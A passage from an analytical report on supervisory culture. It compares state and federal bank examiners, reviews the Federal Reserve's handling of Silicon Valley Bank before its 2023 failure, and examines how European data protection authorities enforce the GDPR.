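| Upgrade | 1,332 | 1,619 |

Agarwal and colleagues say federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. On these counts, the ratio is 1.6 for all downgrades and 2.2 for serious ones. The gap was widest in the management rating, where examiners have the most room for judgement, and narrowest in the liquidity rating.

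Banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits, and held slightly more capital, while a federal agency was in charge. These effects were small, but they suggest that federal examiners made banks fix problems as well as giving them lower ratings. Some banks began adjusting their books two quarters before the federal visit, which would make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

### Why state examiners were more lenient

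The best-supported explanation for why state examiners go easier on banks is that they worry about the local economy. A harsh rating can lead to a closure or a takeover by an out-of-state bank, and the state then loses jobs and lending. The gap between federal and state ratings was about 50% wider when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, and about 20% wider when its house price growth was one standard deviation lower.

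Some evidence also pointed to a shortage of resources. States that spent more of their budget on training were closer to the federal standard, as were states with more experienced examiners, although both results were only weakly significant. The number of examiners per bank and the budget relative to the banks' assets made no detectable difference, so the examiners' skill, rather than their number, seems to have mattered.

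Capture by the banks had the least support as an explanation for leniency. Neither a state's record of corruption convictions nor its ranking for integrity laws predicted leniency. To test for a revolving door, the researchers collected examiners' online CVs and calculated how many had moved to jobs in finance. The states with the most movers were the strictest, the opposite of what we would expect if examiners were lenient in the hope of such jobs. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that banks hire good examiners, and that lenient states had fewer of them.

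State examiners were especially lenient with large banks, which fits all of these explanations. Large banks pay higher fees to state banking departments, whereas the Fed and the FDIC charge nothing for examinations. But large banks also employ more people and are harder to understand.

The gap between state and federal ratings is better established than the explanations for it, which changed between drafts of the study. In the first draft, from January 2012, Agarwal and colleagues offered capture as one reason for leniency, citing the large banks and their fees. They also found that states with more experienced examiners were more lenient, and suggested that long-serving staff grow close to the banks. In the 2013 version, they reversed the finding on experience and rejected capture as an explanation. In both versions, federal examiners made well over half of the downgrades.

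### The state supervisors' reply

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents the state officials, objected to the 2012 draft in a letter to the researchers (CSBS 2012). Its main complaint was that the study misunderstood how examinations work. State and federal examiners often take part in the same examination, especially when a downgrade is likely. The "lead agency" manages the process and completes the report, but both agencies decide the rating. If they cannot agree, each can issue its own, though this is rare. A joint rating therefore cannot generally be credited to one agency.

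This is a reasonable description of joint examinations, but it does not explain the gap. If the agencies decided every rating together, it would not matter which one led, and β would be zero. Joint decisions make the agencies look more alike than they are. If, for example, half of all examinations were joint and produced the same rating whoever led, the gap in the other half would have to be 0.19, twice the measured average.

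Joint examinations could create a false gap between state and federal ratings only if federal agencies tended to lead when a bank was already in trouble. *Supervising Failing Banks* shows that this does happen, with federal agencies leading 60% of all examinations but 87% of those in a bank's last year before failure. The rotation study largely avoids this problem because it covers only banks rated 1 or 2 at their previous examination and excludes special and concurrent examinations. The FDIC and the states routinely examine larger banks jointly, but Agarwal and colleagues report that neither dropping the larger FDIC-supervised banks nor dropping cases where the next examination came early affected their results. The state supervisors could not check any of this because they lacked the same access to the ratings.

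CSBS was more persuasive on what the gap means. It complained that the draft had no evidence of capture, and the researchers later withdrew capture as an explanation. CSBS also rejected the presumption that the harsher rating must be correct, arguing that good supervision needs both federal examiners' national view of emerging problems and state examiners' knowledge of local conditions.

### Whether the harsher rating is the better one

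Agarwal and colleagues looked for signs that leniency was harmful. They found that states where state examiners were most lenient compared with federal ones also had more bank failures. A bank was also more likely to become a "problem bank", meaning one rated 4 or 5, if federal examiners had rated it much more harshly than state examiners in the past.

Neither result is conclusive. Local recessions cause banks to fail and, according to the study, make state examiners more lenient, so leniency and failure could occur together without one causing the other. Problem-bank status is itself a rating, so the second result may arise partly because examiners who were harsh once were harsh again.

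The introduction of rotation in the 1990s is a better test. Before then, state and federal examiners both supervised these banks in every cycle. Afterwards, federal examiners took part only in every other cycle. The banks' ratings then improved by 0.08 of a notch compared with similar banks whose supervision had not changed, and they reported fewer bad loans. Nothing suggests that these banks had suddenly become healthier, so less federal scrutiny is the likely reason.

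*Supervising Failing Banks*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report by Correia, Luck and Verner, goes furthest in measuring the effects of strictness. When Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, some banks had just had a state examination and were due a federal one, while others had just had their federal examination. The two groups looked alike beforehand, so it was close to chance which banks faced the stricter federal examiners early in the crisis. That first examination had lasting effects because supervisors were short of staff and concentrated on banks they had already marked as troubled.

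Banks that met stricter supervision admitted more losses and paid smaller dividends. Their chance of failing rose by 3.2 percentage points, in a sample where 3.4% of banks failed. A bank "fails" in these data when it is closed, and supervisors nearly always make that decision, so this result need not contradict the finding that lenient states had more failures. Of 557 failures since 2000, all but 28 fell on a Friday, the FDIC's preferred day for closing banks. Strict supervisors closed banks that lenient ones would have left open, and did so about a year sooner.

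The cost of each failure is therefore a better measure of a supervisor's work than the number of failures. The average failure cost the insurance fund about 23% of the bank's assets, and losses relative to assets were around 9% lower under strict supervision. Part of the saving may have come from closing banks that were in better condition to begin with.

But strictly supervised banks also cut their lending, including types of loan that had held up fairly well in the crisis. Agarwal and colleagues had found no such effect over the whole period they studied. A state examiner who was lenient with a bank in 2009 may therefore have helped local firms keep borrowing, at the insurance fund's expense.

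### What supervisors knew and what they did

The same report separates detecting problems from acting on them better than most research on supervision. It covers more than 200,000 examinations between 2000 and 2023. In the year before failure, 87% of failing banks' ratings were 4 or 5, and only 7% were 1 or 2. Silicon Valley Bank was an exception, with a rating of 2 before it collapsed in 2023.

Examiners were good at recognising banks that were close to failure, but much weaker at detecting trouble early. Over the five years before failure, just over half of the ratings were still a 1 or a 2. Beyond the short term, simple financial ratios predicted failure better than the examiners' ratings did.

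Once examiners knew a bank was in trouble, they usually acted. In the last year before a bank failed, they returned every 177 days on average, compared with 415 days for all banks. At least 80% of failing banks faced a public enforcement action from a federal agency at some point, compared with about 35% of survivors. But only about a quarter of failing banks faced prompt corrective action, the most drastic measure, which forces a bank to raise new capital and restricts what it can do.

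The statute is a simpler possible explanation than timidity. Supervisors can use this power only after a bank's reported capital falls below a legal threshold, and many banks do not cross it until just before they fail, which leaves little time to act. For these banks, the wording of the statute limited what even a determined supervisor could do.

But examiners can loosen that limit by making a bank correct its accounts. In the five years before failure, a failing bank's ratio of capital to assets fell by about 9 percentage points, and about 4 of those points came from revisions to figures it had already submitted. Revisions rose sharply after examinations and, among banks in the rotation, rose more when a federal agency had led. A thorough examiner can therefore make a bank legally subject to a power that a less thorough examiner could not use. This makes it hard to say whether powers matter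 more than the way staff do their work, since each affects how much the other achieves.

### Banks that change supervisor

A bank can leave the rotation by exchanging its state charter for a national one, which puts it under another federal agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). A national bank can also switch to a state charter. Colonial Bank moved from state to national supervision in 2003. In 2008, when the OCC was preparing to downgrade it, the bank moved back to a state charter, and it failed the next year.

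Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, examined whether banks get better ratings after switching charters. Among national banks rated 3, about a third of those that kept their charter got a better rating at the next examination, compared with about two thirds of those that switched. For state banks, the figures were a third of those that stayed and half of those that switched.

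Supervisors are supposed to turn away weak applicants, so the banks that switched may have been healthier to begin with. Rezende accounted for this using the fees that the OCC and the states charge. Fees depend partly on ratings, so he calculated what each supervisor would have charged if banks had differed only in size. Differences in these fees lead some banks to switch for reasons unrelated to their health. Using these differences, he estimated that switching raised a bank's chance of a rating of 1 or 2 to almost 100%. Yet banks that had switched went on to fail more often than others with the same rating, which suggests that their new ratings were too generous.

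Ratings improved after moves in both directions. Banks that moved to the OCC also became more likely to be rated sound, which we wouldn't expect if states were lenient simply because of their culture. In both cases, the regulator gained a new bank and its fees. The OCC depends almost entirely on fees, as many state departments do, so both have a reason to welcome newcomers. A more innocent explanation is that the new regulator may not have known the bank well. After Silverton Bank joined the OCC in 2007, its first full examination wasn't until June 2008, 17 months after its last one instead of the required 12. The OCC then downgraded it from 2 to 5.

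In 2010 Congress made it harder for banks to switch supervisors and abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency that oversaw savings banks and had a reputation for leniency. Its banks passed to stricter supervisors, mainly the OCC. *Supervising Failing banks* summarises a study of the effects by João Granja and Christian Leuz, which found that the new supervision prompted banks to correct weaknesses in their management and lending practices, and that they went on to lend more. Strict supervision reduced credit in the middle of a crisis, but here it seems to have made banks better at lending.

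Fees from banks funded both the abolished agency and the OCC, so the source of their money cannot by itself explain why one was stricter. Culture could therefore explain more of the difference here than in the charter-switching results. But closing an agency changes its leadership, procedures and political position along with its culture, and the study cannot separate the effects of these changes.

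### Culture or incentives

The rotation shows that who supervises a bank changes the outcome even when the rules are identical, but it does not show that culture is the reason. The Fed, a central bank, and the FDIC, an insurer, are very different organisations, so their strictness ought to differ if each agency's own culture set its standards. Yet both rated banks more harshly than state examiners did by almost exactly the same amount, 0.096 of a notch for the Fed and 0.095 for the FDIC. That suggests a cause they share, such as their distance from the local economy or the fact that they do not charge for examinations. The two agencies were less alike in their share of downgrades, with the Fed making 73% of those among its banks and the FDIC 60% among its own.

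The effect of unemployment on leniency could also come from either culture or politics, since an examiner who sees local jobs as part of the task and one who fears the governor would both grow more lenient in a recession. Agarwal and colleagues found more leniency in states where the legislature had a say in the banking department's budget, a possible sign of political pressure, but the effect disappeared once they controlled for other factors.

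None of these studies measured what examiners thought their job was. An anonymous survey could have asked state and federal examiners, in a good year, whether a bank's importance to its town should affect its rating. If the answers predicted which examiners rated banks leniently in the next recession, even among departments with similar budgets and political overseers, the case for culture as an explanation would be much stronger. Comparisons between European data protection authorities have the same gap, since those authorities also share one law but depend on different member states for their budgets.

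## The Federal Reserve and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Like the banks in the rotation studies, Silicon Valley Bank had two supervisors, California's banking department and the Federal Reserve. It collapsed in March 2023, two days after announcing a large loss. By then its examiners had been recording serious weaknesses for more than a year. Bank supervision is normally secret, but the Fed published more than two dozen of its letters, examination results and warnings about this bank, so outsiders can compare what Fed staff knew with what they did. Several reviews have tried to explain why the staff were so slow to act. Most blame culture, though they disagree about what was wrong with it.

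### How the bank grew and collapsed

The bank's customers were mainly technology and life sciences companies and the venture capital funds that invested in them. These customers had plenty of cash while interest rates were low, and the bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put most of the new deposits into long-term bonds. About 94% of its deposits were above the $250,000 limit of government insurance, so customers with large balances had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

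Rising interest rates in 2022 reduced the market value of Silicon Valley Bank's bonds. Technology companies also began to draw down their deposits. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's own review, the bank announced on 8 March 2023 that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. Managers expected another $100 billion to leave on 10 March, which would have brought the total to about 85% of deposits. California closed the bank that day. The law firm Davis Polk cites an official estimate that the failure cost the deposit insurance fund $16.1 billion.

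### What examiners found and what they did

The Fed divides supervision between its Board in Washington, which writes the rules, and twelve regional Reserve Banks, which examine most firms on the Board's behalf. The San Francisco Reserve Bank supervised Silicon Valley Bank lightly while that bank had less than $100 billion in assets. Scheduled supervision hours fell by over 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, even though the bank was growing fast.

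In February 2021 the bank moved into the group for larger firms, which face stricter supervision. The Fed had no plan for the handover and began building the new team only after the move. The San Francisco Fed asked for 20 people, up from about eight, but the team had 15 full-time staff at the end of 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's records.

An examiner's usual tool is the supervisory finding, a formal instruction to fix a problem. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

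| Date | What supervisors found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | Flaws in how the bank managed interest rate risk | Advised the bank, but issued no finding |
| November 2021 | Weak planning for a loss of deposits | Issued six findings and put off a downgrade |
| May 2022 | Ineffective board oversight, risk management and internal audit | Issued three findings |
| From July 2022 | The bank repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress test | Treated the shortfall as an operational matter |
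| August 2022 | Governance below the required standard | Lowered the overall rating from 2 to 3 and planned an enforcement agreement |
| November 2022 | Unreliable models of interest rate risk | Issued one finding and planned another downgrade |
| December 2022 | Clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year | Sent a memo to senior officials |

Examiners detected some of the bank's problems. They identified its weak liquidity planning 16 months before the run and its weak governance ten months before. But they underestimated the risk from its deposits, because a standard measure counted large uninsured accounts as a stable source of funding. They gave the bank's liquidity the top rating until 2021. They also didn't regard interest rate risk as material until late 2022, although the bank had breached its own limits on that risk on and off since 2017.

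Supervisors mostly failed to act. In autumn 2021 the new team considered rating the bank's governance as deficient, but officials in San Francisco and Washington decided that they lacked the evidence, since the previous team had called the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. As a result, the first downgrade since at least 2017 came in August 2022. (*Supervising Failing Banks* gives the bank's rating before its collapse as 2, but the August letter had already lowered it to 3.) The failed stress tests broke a federal regulation and should have led examiners to issue an urgent finding, but they never did.

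The enforcement agreement, a memorandum of understanding, took longest. This is a private document in which a bank promises to fix specific problems. The San Francisco Fed, two groups of Board staff and the California regulator all helped decide the wording. It was still a draft after more than seven months, and the bank failed before anyone delivered it.

A faster agreement might not have saved the bank. By the second half of 2022, the bonds had already lost much of their value, and selling them would have turned paper losses into real ones. The Fed's reviewers judged that better preparations to borrow from the Fed would probably not have prevented the failure either, but might have made it more orderly.

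### Barr's diagnosis

Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, asked for a review three days after the bank closed. Fed staff who had not supervised the bank wrote it in under seven weeks. In the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023), they acknowledged that they had the benefit of hindsight and said that further work might lead to different conclusions. They held the bank's managers directly responsible, but also criticised the supervisors and the policies they worked under.

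Some of those policies were rules. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which strict federal standards automatically apply to a bank, and in 2019 the Fed eased its requirements for banks the size of Silicon Valley Bank, a change known as tailoring. The reviewers estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about 9% short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022, and about 17% short in February 2023. It would have had to address the shortfall even if its examiners were timid. But the reviewers conceded that the bank might have limited its growth to avoid the stricter rules.

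The reviewers also blamed a change in supervisory culture and practice under Randal Quarles, who held Barr's job until October 2021. No written policy required examiners to hold back, but in interviews staff repeatedly described pressure to reduce the burden on banks, meet a higher standard of proof and show due process. They gathered more evidence before acting, and sometimes did not act at all. In 2021, for example, they told the bank to expect an enforcement agreement about its information technology, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

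Quarles said the review contained "no evidence" that his changes had prevented effective supervision (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog, a commentator on bank regulation, called the conclusions about supervisors' diminished role the most interesting in the review and "also the most nebulous". The staff interviewed had an obvious reason to blame their former leader, and the reviewers found it hard to judge how much the shift had mattered.

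In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal quote Quarles as saying in 2018, before the bank failed, that changing the Fed's supervisory culture would be "the most consequential thing I do". So he did set out to change it, but the direction of that change is disputed. Quarles says he told examiners to stop fussing over routine matters and concentrate on dangers such as interest rate and liquidity risk. Davis Polk points out that the public cannot check this because it has no transcript of his meetings with examiners.

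Barr's reviewers also mentioned resources. Between 2016 and 2022, the banking industry's assets grew by 37%, while the number of Fed supervisors fell by 3%. That is about 29% fewer supervisors per dollar of bank assets, before adjusting for inflation.

### The case against the examiners

The Fed's inspector general, an internal watchdog with its own legal duty to investigate costly bank failures, reported in September 2023. Davis Polk, a law firm that also used its comparison of the two reports to argue against tighter rules for large banks, judged the inspector general's report more critical of the supervisory staff. The inspector general found that managers had assigned too few examiner hours to the bank and that the early examiners had experience mainly with smaller firms. Examiners later concentrated on how the bank managed risk and paid too little attention to the risk itself. Even after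 the Board put the bank's parent company on a watch list for interest rate risk in June 2022, the team did not look closely at the growing losses in the bank's bonds.

On Davis Polk's reading, the inspector general found harm from the 2018 law only while the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets, and did not blame Quarles for making supervisors timid. But the inspector general also found that staff believed they should supervise banks in that range just like smaller ones. This shared assumption about the job came from their understanding of a statute, so culture and law are not really separate explanations here.

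The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended managerial remedies, including guidance that would make examiners weigh future risks and financial indicators together. The head of the Fed's supervision division accepted the recommendations.

Jeremy Newell made a stronger version of the complaint about misplaced attention. He is a lawyer and a senior fellow at the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, though he told a House subcommittee that he was speaking for himself. Newell (2023), in *Testimony of Jeremy R. Newell*, argued that examiners were "plenty assertive", just about the wrong things. He sorted the 31 open findings by subject:

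| Subject | Open findings |
|---|---|
| Information technology and security | 13 |
| Liquidity | 6 |
| Lending and credit | 3 |
| Governance, audit and risk management | 3 |
| Outside suppliers | 2 |
| Money laundering controls | 2 |
| Interest rate risk | 1 |
| Trust services | 1 |

Newell says that even the findings on liquidity and interest rates were mostly about the bank's procedures for measuring risk, when supervisors should have demanded that it take less risk. He blames a supervisory culture that has shifted from checking whether banks are sound towards something like management consulting.

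Examiners issued 54 findings to Silicon Valley Bank from 2019 onwards, which seriously weakens the claim that Quarles had made them passive. But a finding is a mild measure, and the record suggests that examiners issued findings readily while hesitating to downgrade the bank or take enforcement action.

Newell's argument has weaknesses too. Some of the procedural findings were about problems that proved critical in the run. In November 2021 examiners criticised the bank's emergency funding plan and the way it classified its deposits. A count of findings also doesn't show how examiners divided their time. Newell admits that outsiders can't work this out, because the Fed published only the documents it considered relevant to the failure.

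His best evidence is a 2009 report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on the lessons of the financial crisis, which urged supervisors to study banks' systems less and their actual risks more. It described the same fault 14 years before Silicon Valley Bank failed, so hindsight about that failure cannot have shaped it. However, it gave no way to predict which bank would fail, and most banks that the Fed supervised in the same way survived.

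### The review that Bowman commissioned

Michelle Bowman, who now holds the post Barr and Quarles held, had been calling for an independent review since June 2023. The Fed eventually hired Starling, a consulting firm, to lead one. On the Fed's web page about the project, *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, officials describe Barr's review as internal, with a short deadline and limited scope.

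Bowman presented the first results in London on 18 September (*Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*, 2026). *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*, by the journalist Liezel Once (2026), reports that Bowman said staff "knew, or should have known" about the bank's weaknesses as early as March 2022. Starling blamed a "long-standing culture of risk aversion", in which examiners felt personally safer doing nothing than risking a mistake. Confusion over who had the authority to decide made this worse. Starling concluded that neither Quarles nor the 2018 tailoring law caused the delays.

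"Knew, or should have known" covers two different failures. Examiners may have found the problems and failed to act, or they may have missed problems they should have found. By October Bowman was making the firmer claim that supervisors had known of the major weaknesses at least nine months before the collapse, according to EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026). The record supports that claim for governance and liquidity planning, but much less clearly for the concentrated deposits.

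Starling's review has so far used little new evidence. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, describes the preliminary work as an assessment of what three earlier government reviews concluded. Another consultancy, Charles River Associates, contributed a new analysis of social media, which found that 96% of the online discussion of the run came after the bank was already doomed. Barr's reviewers had thought that social media fuelled the withdrawals. In a July letter to the Fed's inspector general, also published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren cited press reports that Starling had struggled to interview former officials and obtain documents. It had asked for more time, and for help with its legal costs if Congress questioned it.

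Stephen J. Scott, Starling's co-founder and chief executive, leads the investigation. The firm advises clients on culture in finance, publishes reports on the culture of banks and their supervisors, and reserves some material for members. This business gives it a commercial reason to find that culture was the problem. Warren and Blumenthal asked Bowman whether Starling also hoped to sell software or analytics to the Fed.

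Another objection is political. Quarles chaired Starling's April 2026 report on supervision, which already named "cultural drift" among the causes of recent bank failures, and he had written and spoken for Starling since 2023. Bowman had voted for the 2019 tailoring rule. Scott promised "facts, not politics", but Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* that observers doubted it. Warren called the results an attempt to rewrite history. She is a partisan critic of Bowman, but the conflict of interest she describes is real.

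Starling's finding of risk aversion is believable anyway, because Barr's reviewers had described much the same behaviour three years earlier, in a review hostile to Quarles. The decision to clear Quarles is harder to accept. Bowman noted that he left office in October 2021, before the bank's problems became most apparent. But examiners dropped the technology agreement that same year, and they can keep acting on a leader's expectations after he leaves. The Fed has not released Starling's full report, so outsiders can't see its evidence on this point.

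Bowman cleared the tailoring law only of causing the delays in supervisory action. Barr's reviewers argued separately that the old rules would have made the bank hold more liquid assets whatever its supervisors did. Prompt supervision and stricter rules could each have helped, so evidence about one does not settle whether the other would have.

### The 2026 reorganisation

Bowman began cutting the Board's Division of Supervision and Regulation before Starling delivered its findings, and has reduced it by about 30%. In response to the findings, the Fed now requires examination teams to report monthly to the heads of supervision on any matter where they were unsure whether to act. It has also given examiners more flexibility to respond to serious weaknesses, according to Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026). Bowman presented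 Starling's work as support for the new reporting, and in testimony published on 30 November she linked it to the wider restructuring, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026).

There is a reasonable case for these changes. San Francisco had the formal authority to change ratings, but it waited for agreement from Board staff, who also graded its performance. With fewer people in Washington to consult, supervisors might decide faster. If examiners must report their doubts every month, they can no longer treat silence as the safe choice. If Newell is right that supervisors spend their time on minor matters, a smaller staff could do less of that work without missing the serious risks.

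One argument against the cuts is that the bank had already received too little supervision as it grew, as both Barr's reviewers and the inspector general found in 2023. The number of Fed supervisors relative to bank assets fell 29% over six years, and Bowman has now made a cut of similar size to the Washington division alone. If the cuts drive out people who understand large banks, the new team for the next fast-growing bank may be as inexperienced as Silicon Valley Bank's early examiners were. Gailmard and Patty's model also predicts that officials who fear for their jobs will have less reason to become experts.

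Monthly reports might not have helped in this case either, because senior officials already had the warnings. On 1 December 2022 the team sent its memo about the outflows to the head of supervision in San Francisco and the deputy director of the division in Washington. In February 2023 the Board received a briefing that named the bank as an example of serious risk. The agreement was still a draft in March.

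### The same word for opposite faults

| Diagnosis | Fault | Cure |
|---|---|---|
| Barr's reviewers | Leaders made examiners less assertive | Stricter rules and more forceful supervision |
| Inspector general | Examiners planned poorly and gave too much attention to process | Plans and guidance that focus on the main risks |
| Newell | Examiners were assertive about the wrong things | Fewer demands about process, more attention to financial risk |
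| Starling and Bowman | Examiners had long been afraid to act without certainty | Monthly reports and more flexibility, alongside a smaller staff |

Barr's reviewers and Starling describe almost the same habit, of examiners wanting certainty before they would act, but disagree about its origin. The reviewers trace it to Quarles, who took office in 2017, while Starling considers it long-standing. Who is to blame and what to change depend on which account is right. If Quarles introduced the habit, supervisors should have been bolder before he arrived. The wider record gives some support to Starling, since examiners were already late to downgrade failing banks in the years before Quarles. But they may have been late because they missed the problems rather than because they were afraid to act.

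Newell's diagnosis is nearly the opposite of Barr's. Barr's reviewers thought that demands for due process had slowed examiners down. Quarles, in his opening letter to Starling's April report, called for more due process for banks and less discretion for supervisors. His position fits poorly with Starling's later finding that supervisors were too afraid to use the discretion they had.

A culture common to the whole Fed also does not easily explain why this case was unusual. Supervisors recognised most other failing banks as deeply troubled in their last year, but they never rated Silicon Valley Bank worse than a 3. Unlike most of those banks, it grew past a regulatory threshold within a few years, changed supervisory teams on the way, and failed in a sudden run. The Fed was also not the only slow supervisor. Signature Bank in New York failed in the same month under the supervision of the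 FDIC, which Quarles did not run. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed both failures and called for faster escalation.

All four diagnoses came after the failure, when everyone knew which warnings had mattered. The closest thing to a measurement made beforehand is the annual grade that Board staff gave San Francisco's supervision. For 2022 they rated its work on large banks "Strong", the top grade, and praised the Silicon Valley Bank team for its "superior ability". Either the staff were measuring the wrong qualities, or the Fed then regarded building a case carefully and by consensus as good supervision.

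## European data protection authorities enforcing one law

Silicon Valley Bank was one failure under one set of supervisors. Data protection allows a wider comparison because about thirty national authorities enforce the same regulation, with very different results. In 2025 the Slovak authority issued 542 fines and the Irish authority four, yet the Irish fines were worth over a thousand times as much. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the national authorities sit, published these figures in its annual report, *Clarity in action* (2026). Culture might explain such differences, but so might workload, money and where companies have their headquarters.

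### One law and a lead authority

The GDPR covers almost any organisation that handles personal data about people in the EU. The organisation needs a legal basis for using the data, such as the person's consent. It must also explain what it does with the data, keep it secure, and, with some exceptions, give people a copy of their data or erase it on request. Every national authority can demand information, enter premises and audit organisations. It can also warn or reprimand an organisation, order it to comply, ban it from using data, and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

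The authorities are less equal in practice. Officials told FRA, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, that in many member states the organisations they investigate have no duty to cooperate. In Denmark, courts set the fines.

A company that operates in several member states deals mainly with the authority in the country of its main EU establishment. This lead authority investigates, drafts a decision and sends it to the other authorities concerned, which can object. If the lead authority accepts their objections, it revises the draft. Otherwise, the Board settles the dispute and the lead authority must follow its ruling. In an emergency, another authority can act alone, but only on its own territory and for at most three months. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, which mattered in the first cases against AI products.

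The rule concentrates the largest cases in a few countries. Ireland's authority leads cases involving Google, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft because their European headquarters are there. In 2021 it received 21% of all complaints that authorities referred to one another, according to ICCL's *2021 DPA report* (2021). It has imposed €4.04 billion of the €7.1 billion in fines since 2018, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). That total is weak evidence of how strict the Irish authority is, because few other authorities lead cases involving companies that large.

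Disputes between authorities are more informative because several authorities judge the same company under the same law. *Data Protection Day* (2025), by the privacy group noyb, describes two such cases, both based on noyb's own complaints about Meta, the owner of Facebook. Both had to go to the Board before the Irish authority fined Meta a total of almost €1.6 billion. The Irish authority also went to court to contest the Board's powers in three disputes.

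These cases resemble the bank rotation test, but they are weaker evidence because only contested cases reach the Board and nobody assigns them on a fixed schedule. As with the leniency of state bank examiners, the cause is also unclear. The Irish authority may have thought its job called for milder enforcement, or it may have worried about an industry that matters more to Ireland than to the countries that objected.

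The Board has issued no binding decisions for two years, although cross-border cases rose from 350 in 2024 to 414 in 2025, according to Mondaq. The Board takes this as a sign of growing consensus. It could also mean that authorities have become less willing to object to one another's drafts.

### Measuring how strict an authority means to be

Fines alone are a poor guide to an authority's approach, because an authority that wants to be strict may lack the staff to act. Ido Sivan-Sevilla (2024), in *Varieties of enforcement strategies post-GDPR*, therefore measured strategy and action separately. He first interviewed 16 people, including current and former staff of the authorities, to learn which choices the authorities face. He then surveyed the authorities and added information from official evaluations and legal reports. Seventeen national authorities and the regional one in Hamburg gave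 complete answers. Ireland, Luxembourg, Italy and Spain are missing from the sample, so the study doesn't cover some of the most important enforcers.

The survey covered eight choices, four about how widely an authority looks for breaches and four about how readily it punishes them.

| Breadth of monitoring | Coercion |
|---|---|
| Accepts complaints from anyone, not only the people affected | Fines without first giving a second chance |
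| Has to deal with every complaint | Fines without first issuing a warning |
| Starts investigations on its own initiative | Did not go easy on companies while the GDPR was new |
| Widens an investigation beyond the original complaint | Names the companies it investigates |

Each "yes" earned one point and each "sometimes" half a point, so an authority could score from 0 to 4 on each dimension. A conference draft of the study, *Data Protection Gatekeepers post-GDPR*, lists the individual scores and sorts most of the authorities into three clusters.

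| Breadth of monitoring | Coercion | Authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | Medium to high | Belgium, Estonia, Hungary, the Netherlands, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia |
| Medium to wide | Low | Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Latvia, Poland, the United Kingdom |
| Medium | High | Austria, Iceland |

Four authorities did not fit the pattern. France had the widest monitoring of all and medium coercion, while Sweden monitored narrowly but punished readily. Bulgaria scored low on both dimensions, and Hamburg combined medium monitoring with low coercion. Almost half of the 18 authorities had what Sivan-Sevilla calls a strategy of high deterrence, in which they looked widely for breaches and punished them fairly quickly. The shared regulation had produced some convergence on strictness, but the authorities were still far from a single European approach.

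### What the authorities did

For 15 of the authorities, Sivan-Sevilla could compare these strategies with how each one acted in 2019 and 2020. He measured the tendency to investigate as investigations divided by complaints, and the tendency to fine as the share of enforcement measures that were fines. The first measure can exceed 100%, as it did in Slovenia, because some investigations start without a complaint.

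The authorities' actions matched their strategies poorly. Nine of the 15 authorities investigated about a third of their complaints or fewer, and 11 used fines in less than half of their enforcement measures. In a summary for the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Trends in Privacy Enforcement* (2021), Sivan-Sevilla found no clear correlation between strategy and action for either investigations or fines. In the draft's scores, the correlation between breadth of monitoring and tendency to investigate is almost exactly zero, and the correlation between coercion and tendency to fine is about −0.04.

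| Authority | Breadth (0–4) | Coercion (0–4) | Investigations per 100 complaints | Fines as share of measures | Complaints per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | 3 | 3 | 8 | 9% | 200 |
| Slovakia | 3 | 3 | 61 | 47% | 3 |
| Belgium | 3 | 3 | 18 | 46% | 5 |
| Netherlands | 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 24% | 140 |
| Estonia | 3 | 2 | 27 | 5% | 33 |
| Czech Republic | 3 | 0 | 3 | 83% | 25 |
| Bulgaria | 1 | 1.5 | 74 | 77% | 20 |

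Workload may explain some of the differences in how often authorities investigate complaints, but not all of them. Romania and Slovakia had the same scores for strategy, and both said they lacked resources, but Romania had about 200 complaints per employee to Slovakia's three and investigated a far smaller share of them. The Netherlands and Estonia gave the same answers to all eight questions, and again the busier authority investigated much less. However, Belgium had almost as few complaints per employee as Slovakia but investigated only 18% of them. Across all 15 authorities, Sivan-Sevilla found only a weak correlation, 0.17, between staff per complaint and the tendency to investigate.

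### Comparing authorities with fuzzy sets

With so few cases, ordinary statistics cannot reliably separate the effects of several causes. Sivan-Sevilla instead used fuzzy-set comparison, which identifies combinations of conditions that regularly occur with an outcome. The researcher scores each case from 0 to 1 for how fully it meets each condition. For example, on technical expertise, an authority with fewer than two technical specialists scored close to 0, one with six scored 0.5, and one with more than 12 scored close to 1. A case's score for a combination of conditions is its lowest score on any of them. Its score for the absence of a condition is 1 minus its score for that condition.

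A condition is sufficient if the outcome is always present at least as strongly as the condition. If x is a case's score on the condition and y its score on the outcome, the formula for how nearly this holds is

consistency = Σ min(x, y) / Σ x

Suppose that the condition is a lack of resources and the outcome is a failure to act in line with strategy. Four authorities might have these invented scores:

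| Authority | Lack of resources (x) | Failure to follow strategy (y) | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
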